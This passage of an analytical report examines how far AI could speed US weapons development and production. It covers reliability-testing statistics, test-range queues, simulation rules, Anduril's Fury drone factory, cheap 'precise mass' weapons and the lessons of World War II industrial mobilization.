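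| Reliability to show with 90% confidence | Trials needed if none fail | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11 | 18 |
| 90% | 22 | 38 |
| 95% | 45 | 77 |
| 99% | 230 | 388 |

Programs for expensive missiles fly far fewer tests than this during development. If all five flights now planned for the Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile succeed, they will show with 90% confidence only that the missile is at least 63% reliable. If the program had kept the original plan of seven flights and all had succeeded, that figure would have been 72%.

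Engineers make up some of the difference by testing parts. If a missile has ten essential parts and each is 99.5% reliable, the missile is about 95% reliable (0.995¹⁰ = 0.951). Testing a valve or a circuit board costs far less than firing a missile. But showing 99.5% reliability takes 460 trials of each part without a failure, and multiplying the reliabilities assumes that parts fail independently.

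Engineers can also test parts under heavier loads than normal so that they wear out sooner. *Accelerated test design and analysis of rolling bearings* (2024) used such tests to estimate a bearing's life at 294 hours and its reliability at 0.945, close to the actual values of 300 hours and 0.95. The method works when the heavier load causes the same kind of failure as normal use. If the load melts the grease, for example, engineers may learn little from the test about how the steel wears.

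The same mathematics limits how fast engineers can adopt a new material. When the failure of one part could bring down an aircraft, US aviation rules generally require engineers to use a strength value that 99% of the material will exceed, with 95% confidence. Without any assumption about how strength varies, establishing that value takes 299 samples, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below 0.05. Even if AI could find an alloy in a week, someone would still have to make the samples and break them to measure their strength.

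Simulation could count toward the total of 45 successful flights. If officials agreed that a missile's simulation was as informative as 20 successful flights, only 25 more would be needed. But the figure of 20 is hard to choose, because if the simulation contains a mistaken assumption, running it a million times won't reveal the mistake.

A military can also decide to accept less certainty. It needs only 11 successful trials to show 80% reliability. That may be enough for a cheap drone that troops can launch in pairs, but an interceptor that protects a city needs stronger evidence.

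### Waiting for a tunnel or a range

AI could produce many more designs that need testing, but it doesn't directly add places to test them. A 2014 Institute for Defense Analyses study, cited by the Congressional Research Service, listed 48 US facilities and mobile assets as critical for hypersonic testing.

| Owner and type | Number |
|---|---|
| Defense Department ground test facilities | 10 |
| Defense Department open-air ranges | 11 |
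| Defense Department mobile assets | 11 |
| NASA facilities | 9 |
| Energy Department facilities | 2 |
| Industry and university facilities | 5 |

Each of these facilities covers only some speeds, temperatures and durations, so they are not interchangeable. The study also found that no US facility could reproduce the combined heat and air loads of flight above Mach 8 at full scale for long enough. Engineers therefore have to fly the vehicle to answer some questions.

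A simple formula from queueing theory shows how sensitive waiting times are to demand. If requests arrive at random, tests vary widely in length and the facility takes them in order, the average time from request to finished test is:

time in years = 1 / (tests the facility can do per year − tests requested per year)

Suppose a wind tunnel can complete 10 test campaigns a year. With eight requests a year, a campaign takes six months on average from request to completion. With nine, it takes a year, and with 9.5, two years. If AI-aided design raised demand from eight requests to nine, the average wait for results would double. Real facilities schedule tests and let urgent ones go first, so the numbers would differ, but queues still grow sharply as a facility approaches full use.

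Surrogates could also shorten the queue. If they let every team skip half of its tunnel tests, demand would drop from eight tests to four and the average time would drop to two months. The outcome depends on whether the number of designs or the number of tests per design changes more. If the number of designs doubles while the number of tests per design halves, the queue stays the same.

AI might also help facilities complete more tests. Jin and Bao (2026), in *Preliminary exploration of test data analysis technology for intelligent system*, propose using language models to analyze data from trials of military AI. This could shorten the gap between tests when engineers are waiting for the analysis. But putting AI into weapons also adds to the testing, partly because it makes their behavior harder to predict.

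The Pentagon is working to expand its capacity for hypersonic flight tests. In January 2025 it awarded a team led by the defense company Kratos a contract worth up to $1.45 billion over five years to fly hypersonic experiments on relatively cheap test vehicles. It has also been converting Global Hawk drones to track hypersonic flights, a job that usually requires ships to move into position along the route. More frequent flights would help AI-aided design by shortening the queue for tests and supplying measurements to correct the surrogate models.

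### Simulation in place of tests

There is a good case for replacing some physical tests with simulations. A simulation can cover thousands of combinations of weather, speed and target, while a flight test covers one. It can also include situations too dangerous or expensive to stage, such as an attack by dozens of missiles at once. Some physical tests add little because engineers already know the answer from similar products.

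Civil aviation authorities accept this argument within limits. US rules for large airliners let a manufacturer prove a structure's strength by analysis, without testing it, only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. The Federal Aviation Administration also accepts computer models in place of some crash tests of aircraft seats, once the manufacturer has checked the model against real tests. An AI-designed wing of a familiar type might therefore need fewer tests than a radically new one.

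The United States has maintained its nuclear weapons without explosive tests since 1992. Its laboratories assess the weapons every year with simulations, inspections and non-nuclear experiments. But the simulations rely on data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions, and the laboratories have mostly been maintaining designs they had already tested. Engineers developing a new kind of hypersonic missile don't have comparable test data.

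The rules for conventional weapons are stricter. US law has long required an operational test, in which troops use a major weapon under realistic conditions, before the weapon goes beyond low-rate production. An assessment based exclusively on computer modeling or simulation doesn't count. Congress could change this, but it would then be relying on simulations just before the military buys hundreds or thousands of copies, when a mistake is most expensive.

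The F-35 fighter shows how simulation can complement live tests but also delay testing. The Pentagon's test ranges couldn't reproduce dense modern air defenses, so it built a simulator in which pilots flew 64 trial missions against them. Building the simulator and showing that it matched the real aircraft took years longer than planned. The pilots finished the trials in September 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, more than four years after the original target.

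AI could have written much of that simulator's code faster, and it might have spotted differences between simulated and real flights. The comparison still needed data from real aircraft, and officials had to decide how closely the two had to match. Since the 2025 cuts to its central testing office, the Pentagon has had fewer people to make such judgments.

For now, even researchers who build surrogates advise caution. *Geometry-Aware Anisotropic Boundary Correction for Aerodynamic Simulation* (2026) recommends using them to speed up detailed simulation, not to replace it, especially in decisions about safety or certification. Surrogates could still save a program a good deal of time by eliminating weak designs early, so that fewer fail at the test range.

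## The Fury combat drone and its Ohio factory

Engineers can also shorten the later steps by designing a weapon that is easy to build. Anduril, a California defense company, says it did this with the Fury, a pilotless jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, scout ahead of them and fire missiles. The Air Force is buying the Fury and a rival drone, the General Atomics Vengeance, under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program. The Fury is a good test of whether a weapon that is easy to build can avoid the usual delays, because Anduril planned for the factory from the start and built it before receiving a production order.

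### Five years from contract to fielding

In April 2024, the Air Force gave Anduril and General Atomics contracts to design, build and test aircraft close to the production version, according to Defense One's *Anduril, General Atomics win more USAF money to develop robot wingmen* (2024). The Fury first flew 18 months later, on October 31, 2025. Anduril announced its Arsenal-1 factory near Columbus, Ohio, in January 2025, began production there in March 2026, and rolled out the first Ohio-built Fury on July 27, 557 days after the announcement, according to Quwa's *Anduril Rolls First Ohio-Built FQ-44A Fury Off the Arsenal-1 Line* (2026).

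On June 17, 2026, the Air Force chose both companies for production, four months ahead of schedule. The contracts cover three batches, and together the companies must deliver at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026). Doshi and colleagues expect fielding to begin in 2029, about five years after the prototype contracts. If it does, the process will have taken less than half the 12-year average for the Pentagon's major programs.

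Some of the work began earlier than these dates suggest. Anduril got the basic design in 2023 by buying Blue Force Technologies, a small company that was already developing it. A county commissioner told the local broadcaster WYSU that the county had spent 20 years preparing sites like the factory's for manufacturers (*Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line*).

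### Parts that are easy to get

Anduril chose a commercial business-jet engine for the Fury. A new fighter engine takes many years to develop, whereas this one already had a factory, suppliers and a safety record. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026) reports that 94% of the Fury's components are commercially available and that its parts list has about 5,000 line items.

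The designers also chose aluminum over titanium, which is harder to machine, and tried to avoid castings and forgings, according to Breaking Defense's *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (2026). Castings are among the parts that have delayed submarines. Many more shops can cut a part from aluminum plate than can cast or forge one, so Anduril should find it easier to replace a supplier that falls behind.

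If the 94% refers to items on the parts list, about 300 of the 5,000 must be custom-made, and any essential one could delay delivery. Commercial parts can also be scarce or come from abroad.

The Air Force has kept most of the Fury's performance secret, so some of what Anduril gave up to make it easy to produce has to be inferred. Its business-jet engine produces far less thrust than a fighter engine, which limits its speed and payload. Forecast International's *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones* (2026) notes that the Fury also carries its weapons externally, while the Vengeance has an internal bay. External mounts are simpler to build, but exposed missiles add drag and make an aircraft easier to see on radar.

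Anduril doesn't seem to have given up range. The Air Force has cited a combat radius of 700 nautical miles (about 1,300 kilometers) for the program's drones, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* (2026). Combat radius is the distance an aircraft can fly out to fight and still return. Anduril says the Fury's is significantly longer than that of current crewed fighters.

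### A line with 22 stations

Arsenal-1 builds the Fury at 22 workstations, each with about the same amount of work. Technicians assemble the structure at the first four, then install the hydraulics, fuel system and electronics, where most quality problems arise. They add the landing gear at station 12, followed by the wings and engine, and use the last three stations for testing.

On one eight-hour shift, an aircraft moves to the next station every five days. If those are working days, each Fury spends 22 weeks on the line, and the factory finishes about 50 a year, which is Anduril's initial goal. Three shifts would do the same 40 hours of work at each station in a day and 16 hours, for an output of about 150 a year. That matches the full capacity Anduril gives. (Breaking Defense puts the three-shift interval at a day and six hours, but this would yield about 200 a year, so "six" is probably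 a slip for "sixteen.")

The lead time includes the wait for engines and other parts as well as the 22 weeks. Anduril has not published a lead time for the Fury.

Anduril started production in Ohio with about 30 workers it had trained in California. At first, these workers follow each aircraft through every station. As Anduril hires more people, each technician will specialize in one station and need to know only about two and a half days' worth of work. Submarine yards cannot shorten training this way and rely on long apprenticeships.

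The factory has few large fixed tools, which Anduril calls "monuments." Workers can move almost everything on the line, and power and other utilities come from overhead. They build each aircraft on a custom cart, and Anduril has made three versions of the cart in response to their suggestions. Each version took about eight weeks. When workers had trouble applying one adhesive correctly, the company decided to stop using it.

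Anduril is less prepared for late parts. While production is slow, the building has plenty of room for workers to set unfinished aircraft aside. At 150 aircraft a year, there will be less room, and the company will depend on suppliers delivering on time.

### Planned and achieved output

| Measure | Plan | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| First Ohio-built Fury | Summer 2026 | July 27, 2026 |
| Yearly output at Arsenal-1 | 50, then 150 | No full year of production yet |
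| Workforce at Arsenal-1 | 250 by the end of 2026, about 4,000 by 2035 | About 30 on the Fury line in March 2026 |
| Air Force fleet, from both companies | At least 150 by the end of the decade, 500 by 2032 | Prototypes and first production aircraft |
| Software for combat missions | One supplier chosen by summer 2027 | Three companies competing |

The first Ohio-built Fury came off the line 18 weeks after production began, slightly faster than the planned pace for one shift. Workers may have put in extra hours or used sections from California. Finishing one aircraft in 18 weeks also doesn't prove that the line can finish one every week. When the aircraft rolled out, the main hangar was still incomplete and a second building was an empty shell.

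Orders may limit output before factory capacity does. The Air Force requested $996.5 million to begin buying CCA drones in fiscal 2027. Its target price is about $30 million each, a third of the price of an F-35, though the program's head, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, says the real cost is lower. At $30 million each, the request would buy about 33 aircraft. If the two companies split the order evenly, Anduril would build about 17, a third of what its line could produce in a year on one shift. Buying 150 Furys a year, enough to fill the line, could cost up to $4.5 billion annually, not counting the other company's drones.

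Even the first lot has to wait for Congress to approve funding. The fiscal year began on October 1, but in late November lawmakers had still not agreed on its defense funding, Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons*. The June contracts came four months early, but they may not have brought production orders forward, because the money for those orders was not due before October.

In September, the Air Force raised its goal to 500 aircraft by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). If it has 150 at the end of 2030, the two companies will have to deliver a combined 175 a year for the next two years. Trevithick (2026) reported in *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted* that General Atomics has brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to help it build more.

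### Where the speed came from

AI seems to have contributed little to the factory's quick start. John Malone, who runs Fury production, told reporters, "We are definitely automation-free to start here." Malone had worked at Tesla, where an attempt to automate everything threatened Model 3 production and the company ended up building some of the cars in a tent. Anduril may use AI in design or planning, but its officials attributed the quick start to a simple aircraft and flexible equipment.

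Anduril saved time by building the factory before it had an order. If it had waited for the June 2026 contract to announce the factory and had then taken the same 557 days, the first Ohio-built Fury would have appeared in late December 2027, 17 months later than it did. If it had waited for Congress to fund the first lot, the drone would have appeared in June 2028 at the earliest.

Anduril could do this because it had money to risk. It has put about $1 billion into Arsenal-1, and Ohio's development agency added a $310 million grant. Patriot suppliers, by contrast, waited for funded orders. Anduril also planned a factory that could make other weapons, including its Roadrunner interceptor drone and Barracuda cruise missile, which made the investment much less risky than a plant tooled for one aircraft.

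The Fury's simplicity suggests that AI could also speed up production by designing weapons around parts that are quick to get. A system that searches thousands of available components and penalizes long delivery times could shorten the wait for every later order. This would help more than designing a missile in a day, which saves little time if the missile needs a special forging from a single supplier.

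Better AI could also change Malone's calculation about robots. Anduril left out a machine that only installs wings because it would be expensive to alter when the wing changes. A general-purpose robot that workers could retrain in a day wouldn't have that drawback. For now, Anduril is considering robots for painting, building subassemblies and moving aircraft between stations.

### Software that lags behind the aircraft

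The aircraft's AI is further from ready than the airframe. The Air Force buys the software that flies combat missions separately from the aircraft, and Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing in two six-month rounds to supply it. The winner must meet the standard for initial capability by summer 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The first Ohio-built Fury therefore left the factory about a year before the Air Force expects to choose the aircraft's main software.

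Better AI could plausibly speed up this part of the program, since much of the work is programming and simulation. But the software still has to work in flight. In July 2026, a Fury released an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a virtual target. *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) reports that by September the drone had flown beside F-35s, but a true demonstration of teamwork with a crewed fighter was still to come.

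A crash in April 2026 showed why flight tests matter even for software. A Vengeance prototype went down near a California airport because its autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity, an error that General Atomics discovered through the crash. The company corrected the software and resumed flights after about six weeks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. That was quick for a weapons program.

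The government owns the standard that connects the software to the airframe, so the Air Force can install software from any of six approved companies on either drone, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. A Fury built in 2027 could therefore benefit from AI developed after it left the factory, though a person must still authorize every weapon release.

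### Comparison with the Vengeance and the F-35

The table sets the two drones beside the F-35A, the Air Force version of the crewed F-35 fighter.

| | Fury | Vengeance | F-35A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development contract | April 2024 | April 2024 | October 2001 |
| First flight | October 2025 | August 2025 | December 2006 |
| Time from contract to first flight | 18 months | 16 months | 62 months |
| Initial fielding | 2029 (forecast) | 2029 (forecast) | August 2016 |
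| Price per aircraft | Under $30 million | Under $30 million | About $82.5 million |

General Atomics' Vengeance flew two months before the Fury and didn't need a new factory. The company has made military drones for decades, based the Vengeance on its experimental XQ-67A, and told FlightGlobal that its existing plants had ample space. Arsenal-1 can't explain the Fury's quick first flight, because the factory hadn't opened yet. More likely, both drones flew early because they built on earlier designs and the Air Force asked for fairly modest aircraft. Anduril's approach to manufacturing will matter more when the Air Force wants a hundred or more Furies a year.

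The F-35 is an unfair benchmark for the drones, whose development looks extremely fast beside it. The F-35 carries a pilot, so it needs a cockpit, an ejection seat and proof that it is safe enough for a person to fly. Its designers had to produce three versions, one of which lands vertically, and combine a powerful new engine with stealth and advanced sensors. The F-35 is also already in service, while the drones' fielding date is a forecast that could slip. And the drones are meant to work with crewed fighters, so the Air Force can't simply replace each F-35 with three Furies for the same price.

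### The case for cheap weapons in quantity

Doshi and colleagues argue that the US should respond to its munitions shortage with "precise mass," meaning drones, sensors and other accurate weapons cheap enough to make and lose in large numbers. They worry that China could attack Taiwan within two years. They say that expensive missiles, fighters and submarines take too long to build to change the outcome of a war that soon, but that Ukraine and Russia have shown a country can multiply drone production in that time.

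Doshi and colleagues' main example is LUCAS, the attack drone the US copied from Iran's Shahed. It costs $35,000, flies about 2,000 kilometers and carries 50 to 150 kilograms. They argue that the Pentagon could order it in large numbers immediately and divide the work among several manufacturers. The Pentagon is also seeking 300,000 short-range drones, whose price should fall to $2,300 each. Doshi and colleagues would put delivery dates ahead of cost and quality, and accept that some investments will fail.

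The Fury is expensive by those standards. At just under $30 million, it costs as much as about 850 LUCAS drones. Doshi and colleagues praise the CCA program's fast schedule but want the Pentagon to order large numbers now instead of waiting for another budget cycle. Arsenal-1 probably has room to build them, and because the software is separate, the Air Force could install it after delivery. The risk is that tests reveal a fault in the airframe after Anduril has built dozens.

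Money alone would not guarantee fast production. Doshi and colleagues report that more than 90% of the funds for precise mass in a 2025 spending law remained unspent in August 2026. An Anduril employee belonged to the study group that advised them, and the company would gain from their proposals, but Doshi and colleagues alone are responsible for the report.

Cheap weapons are poorly suited to some missions. A Tomahawk cruise missile carries a warhead of about 450 kilograms, at least three times a LUCAS payload, so it can destroy sturdier targets. Low speed is also a limitation. A Shahed cruises at about 185 kilometers an hour and would take more than five hours to fly 1,000 kilometers, while a warship moving at 20 knots could travel 200 kilometers in that time. To hit the ship, the drone would need fresh information about its position or a good seeker, and either would raise the drone's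 price. The long flight would also give defenders hours to shoot the drone down.

Distance also limits the Fury. Guam is about 2,700 kilometers from Taiwan, twice the combat radius the Air Force has given for the aircraft. Without refueling, Furies would have to operate from closer bases, such as those in southern Japan, which Chinese missiles can reach more easily. Doshi and colleagues accept that cheap weapons can't entirely replace expensive ones, and favor a mix. They note that the cheap munitions the US already has in abundance need aircraft or ships that can survive long enough to launch them.

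Many cheap weapons depend on the same suppliers as expensive ones for engines, explosives and, in some cases, solid rocket motors. Doshi and colleagues recommend that the government pay to expand production of motors, seekers and propellants. A commercial engine is quick to get only while its manufacturer has spare capacity, so an order for hundreds of Furies could create a queue for engines.

The Fury's main weapon is the AIM-120, an established missile with a rocket motor and a seeker. It is one of nine munitions whose production the Senate wants to increase dramatically. The draft budget in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* provides $40.6 billion for those nine and $1.9 billion for new low-cost munitions. If AIM-120s run short in a war, Anduril could build more Furies without giving the Air Force many more shots at enemy aircraft.

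## American war production, 1940 to 1944

American factories delivered about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, with yearly output doubling each year on average. By comparison, the Air Force now wants 500 combat drones by 2032. The US achieved its wartime growth by converting much of its civilian economy to war production, which it has not done to make shells and missiles for Ukraine. Forecasters of an AI-driven industrial boom often cite this expansion, which shows roughly how fast a rich country can increase physical production once it has workable designs.

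The table gives rounded official counts of aircraft and merchant shipping. The employment figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards* (1945). Dead-weight tons measure how much a ship can carry.

| Year | Military aircraft | Merchant ships (million dead-weight tons) | Shipyard workers in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,000 | Under 1 | 242,000 |
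| 1941 | 19,000 | 1 | 556,000 |
| 1942 | 48,000 | 8 | 1,406,000 |
| 1943 | 86,000 | 19 | 1,723,000 |
| 1944 | 96,000 | 16 | 1,454,000 |

The war took about 40% of national output at its peak, according to *Arsenal of Democracy* (Hacker 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) reports that government purchases of all kinds rose from 9% of GDP to 44%, and that aircraft alone came to 10% of prewar GDP. Forty percent of American GDP today would be more than $12 trillion a year, whereas the Pentagon's budget for fiscal 2026 was about $1 trillion.

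War production left civilians without many goods. The government stopped car production in February 1942, and by the start of 1944, 70% of the country's manufacturing capacity was making military goods.

### Orders before Pearl Harbor

American war production began to expand with British and French orders, years before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The popular account begins mobilization after that attack and has the US outproducing its enemies within two years. In 1938, Britain and France ordered five times as many American aircraft as the US government did, and they were willing to pay for new American factories to make products such as aircraft engines. Hacker notes that industry still needed about two years to fill these orders. When Germany invaded France in May 1940, only a fraction of the aircraft had arrived.

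The next month, the US adopted a $6 billion munitions program to equip 1.2 million soldiers and build factories that could equip 4 million. The Army had started 22 new munitions plants by the end of 1940, and 57% of the War Department's new plant construction was complete when the US entered the war. Shell-filling plants took an average of nine months to build, while no British ordnance plant had taken less than a year.

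Munitions output peaked in the fall of 1943, more than three years after the June 1940 program (Hacker says roughly two and a half) and about five years after the large foreign orders of 1938. Planners had expected mobilization to take 18 months. Coolidge Review's *The Private Sector Goes to War* calls that forecast accurate because American military production was approaching Germany's by December 1941, 18 months after the former General Motors president William Knudsen took charge of the effort. Eighteen months was evidently enough to build much of the capacity, but not to reach full output. American leaders understood that they could not fight the decisive campaigns before 1943.

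Machine tools help explain the long preparation. A factory needs lathes, milling machines and grinders to cut metal to shape before it can make an engine or a gun. Toolmakers need the same machines, and skilled machinists to run them, so their output could not rise quickly. American production of machine tools rose from roughly $200 million in 1939 to $1.3 billion in 1942, then began to fall while weapons output was still climbing. Early weapons orders from Britain and France had given toolmakers a head start. If the US had waited until Pearl Harbor to prepare, a factory with a finished bomber design would still have had to wait for its lathes.

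### Willow Run

Ford's Willow Run plant, near Ypsilanti, Michigan, is the best-known example of this delay. It built the B-24 Liberator, a four-engine bomber that Consolidated Aircraft had designed and first flown in 1939. Charles Sorensen, a Ford executive, sketched the plant in January 1941 and later recalled planning for "a bomber an hour rolling out, 18 planes a day," according to Ann Arbor District Library's *World's Largest Industrial Plant Drew Tens of Thousands to Willow Run* (1987). The plan evidently assumed 18 working hours a day.

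Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant on April 18, 1941, and the first complete B-24 left the plant about 17 months later, in September 1942. According to The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame*, Ford reached the planned rate of one bomber an hour roughly two years after that, around the summer of 1944. Allied armies were already in France by then. At its peak the plant averaged one bomber every 63 minutes, according to The Henry Ford museum's *B-24 Bomber Wing Assembly, Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant, 1944*. The plant took more than three years to reach the planned rate, although Sorensen remembered it taking two years and finishing on schedule.

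Much of the trouble came from applying car-making methods to an aircraft that kept changing. Ford stamped parts with metal dies, which make identical pieces quickly but are expensive to replace. The bomber needed more than 30,000 dies, as many as eight or nine new car models would need, and 900 people worked around the clock to design the critical tooling, according to the Ann Arbor District Library. The Army released eight design changes between September 1940 and December 1941, and more followed after the plant opened. A change that a craftsman could make with a file might require Ford to make new dies and rearrange the line. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* recounts that critics called the plant "Will it Run" and that Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation into wartime waste, visited it twice.

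The Army and industry partly solved this problem by standardizing aircraft. Factories built one version in large numbers, and separate modification centers then adapted each aircraft to its mission.

Ford also struggled to keep workers. It had chosen a rural site partly to limit the power of unions, but there was little housing nearby, and workers left for better jobs in Detroit, according to Michigan Tech. The historian Maury Klein found that as many as half the workers quit in a single month. The first public dormitories for workers opened in February 1943, when the plant already employed about 37,000 people. That April, Ford agreed to move some of the work to other manufacturers.

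AI could have helped with the tooling, which occupied 900 people, and perhaps with the blueprints, of which Ford's engineers produced five miles a day. It could also have made design changes more disruptive. If an AI system had produced a better B-24 design every month, Ford would have had to ignore most of the improvements or keep stopping the line.

### Liberty ships

The Liberty ship was a plain cargo vessel suited to mass production. The first ones took about 240 days from laying the keel to delivery. By late 1943, the average was around 40 days. In November 1942, one yard launched a Liberty ship less than five days after laying its keel, but this was a publicity stunt, and workers had prepared large sections in advance.

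Liberty ships used a simple, old-fashioned steam engine that many companies could build. Yards welded large sections off the slipway, under better working conditions, and then joined them on it, so each ship occupied it for less time. Eighteen yards built 2,708 Liberties to the same design, according to Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler’s Blockade*. West Coast yards run by Henry Kaiser, a construction magnate with no shipbuilding expertise, built a third of them.

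Shipyard employment fell by 268,000 during 1944, yet the yards delivered about 30% more naval tonnage than in 1943. Merchant deliveries fell in cargo capacity but rose slightly in number and actual weight. The Bureau of Labor Statistics credits this largely to experience with building the same or similar ships. It also notes that changing models could interrupt the gains. When yards switched from the Liberty to the faster Victory ship, some had to lay off workers while they prepared.

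Experience explains only part of the Liberty shipyards' productivity gains. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) added archival data on the yards' equipment and the quality of their ships. Accounting for investment changed the estimates of learning, and some of the measured productivity gain came from building lower-quality ships. Several Liberty hulls cracked, and a few ships broke in two. A navy could accept some of that risk in a cargo ship intended to last five years, but not in a nuclear submarine.

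### The learning curve

In 1936, the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described how the cost of an aircraft falls as a factory builds more of them. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) gives the standard form of this learning curve, which for a single production run can be written as:

cost of unit n = a × n^(−b)

Here a is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). On an "80% curve," that factor is 0.8, so b is about 0.322.

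Suppose the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours of labor. The second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. The hundredth takes about 22,700 hours, or 23% of the first, because 100^(−0.322) is about 0.227. The thousandth takes about 11% of the first.

Some authors apply the same formula to the average cost of all units built so far, as *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) does for power plants. On that version of an 80% curve, the hundredth aircraft itself takes only about 15% as much labor as the first. Anyone comparing published learning rates should check which version each is based on.

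At a constant production rate, each doubling of cumulative output takes longer than the last. A factory that builds 10 aircraft a month reaches its hundredth in 10 months. It needs another 10 months to double that total and cut labor per aircraft by a further fifth, and 20 months after that for the next fifth. At the current rate, submarine yards would need more than 22 years to double the 26 Virginia-class boats now in service.

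A falling cost curve doesn't prove that experience caused the fall. The government sent orders to plants it expected to perform well, so some plants may have built more because they were improving. New materials and methods would also have reduced costs over time. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) examined a very large wartime dataset and concluded that experience and general technical progress contributed about equally. If that split applied to an 80% curve, doubling cumulative output would by itself cut costs by about 11%, not 20%.

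Ilzetzki, an economist at the London School of Economics, tried to separate cause from effect using monthly records from 61 aircraft plants. To estimate how demand affected a bomber plant, for example, Ilzetzki used changes in bomber output at all the other plants, because the military's choice between bombers and fighters depended mainly on strategy, not on how well one factory was doing. When demand rose by 1%, the average plant's productivity rose by about a third of a percent, even after allowing for heavier use of its machines.

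### Which lessons AI could supply early

Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle suggests that much of the learning in wartime production happened in the organization rather than in workers' manual skill. Output per worker rose by 240% between Pearl Harbor and the end of the war, even though many of the original craftsmen had joined the military or become supervisors and their replacements often stayed for only a year or two. Managers made room on the crowded floor by keeping only eight to ten days' supply of small parts. They also divided the aircraft into more sections so that more people could work on it at once.

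A later study of shipyards supports this. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) found that the yards lost little or none of what they had learned, which is easier to explain if much of the knowledge was in tools, procedures and layouts. It doesn't show that a factory can keep its knowledge through an 18-year stop, which the Stinger missile line could not do.

AI could supply several of these improvements before the first unit was built. It could simulate the factory floor, plan the flow of parts and prepare instructions for people who had never built an aircraft. In 1941, Douglas Aircraft introduced three-dimensional cutaway drawings that workers could understand without much training, and the rest of the industry copied them. AI might also simplify a design before production. Better manufacturing methods cut the time needed to make a 20 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft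 gun from 132 hours to 35, and some of that saving might have been possible from the start.

Other lessons require physical production, because some errors appear only when tired people assemble slightly imperfect parts. General-purpose robots might copy skills from one another, but the first robot would still have to learn how the real materials behave.

The value of a head start depends on how many units the factory will build. If AI gives a new line the equivalent of ten aircraft's experience on an 80% learning curve, it saves 54% of the labor on the first aircraft. It saves only 3% on the hundredth, because by then the line would have learned most of the same things anyway. The saving over the first hundred aircraft together is about an eighth. AI that kept finding improvements people would have missed could save much more.

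American preparations before the war allow a rough comparison between studying production and practicing it. The Army commissioned production studies to find likely bottlenecks at particular factories. Officials later estimated that the studies had saved at least three months. The Army also placed small "educational orders" with nearly 300 companies to give them practice making difficult items. Winchester estimated that its order had saved a year in expanding production of the M1 rifle. Both estimates come from people with a stake in the programs, and they cover different products, but the larger estimated saving came from making rifles. AI could now make production studies cheap enough to cover thousands of factories, and the Pentagon could use them to decide where to place trial orders.

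### How well the precedent fits today

Hacker concludes that the wartime effort is "more useful as an aspiration than as a model." The U.S. Army's *Forging America's 21st Century Defense Industrial Base* is more optimistic, arguing that wartime production was "not a miracle but the result of deliberate strategic choices" and that the US could apply five lessons from it today, beginning with clear and consistent demand from the government. In *How We Built the Arsenal of Democracy*, Herman (2025) likewise uses the war as the basis for a six-step plan involving both large contractors and smaller, innovative companies.

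Hacker agrees that planning mattered, but places more weight on what the country already had. The history also complicates the Army article's first lesson, because officials changed the requirements for most ordnance at least seven times in 15 months, and the War Production Board, the article's model agency, did not exist until January 1942. Industry expanded anyway, helped by a government that could absorb its mistakes. The Army shipped only half of its 21 million tons of ammunition overseas and used less than a quarter of that in combat.

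The Depression had cut manufacturing output by a third, and the idle machines and workers made the early expansion easier. But the economy was close to full employment by the end of 1941, and most of the growth in aircraft output came later. Ilzetzki found that when demand rose, productivity gains were 60–100% larger at plants already working near their limits than at other plants. The busier plants adopted production-line methods, sent work to other plants and reduced absenteeism. These findings are the best evidence that a busy economy can still expand weapons production quickly. They may not apply fully today, because aircraft makers in 1940 still built largely by hand and had a lot to gain from mass production. Hand-assembled missiles such as the Stinger may also have a lot to gain from it.

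Converting factories also disrupted production at first. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of US Mobilization*, compares the start of the war economy with Ford's change from the Model T to the Model A. Ford's output fell from about 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000 in 1927 while it retooled, then rose sharply. The economic historian Alexander Field argues that shortages and other wartime disruptions reduced productivity further. A country that began converting its factories during a short war might see output fall but not recover before the war ended.

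The US has about 12.6 million manufacturing workers, more than the roughly 10 million it had in 1940. But their share of nonfarm jobs has fallen from about a third to 8%, so a smaller share of a weapons factory's potential recruits have factory experience. Employment in the defense industry also fell, from 3 million in 1985 to 1.1 million in 2021. But the wartime shipyards increased their workforce tenfold in three and a half years, mostly with people who had never built a ship.

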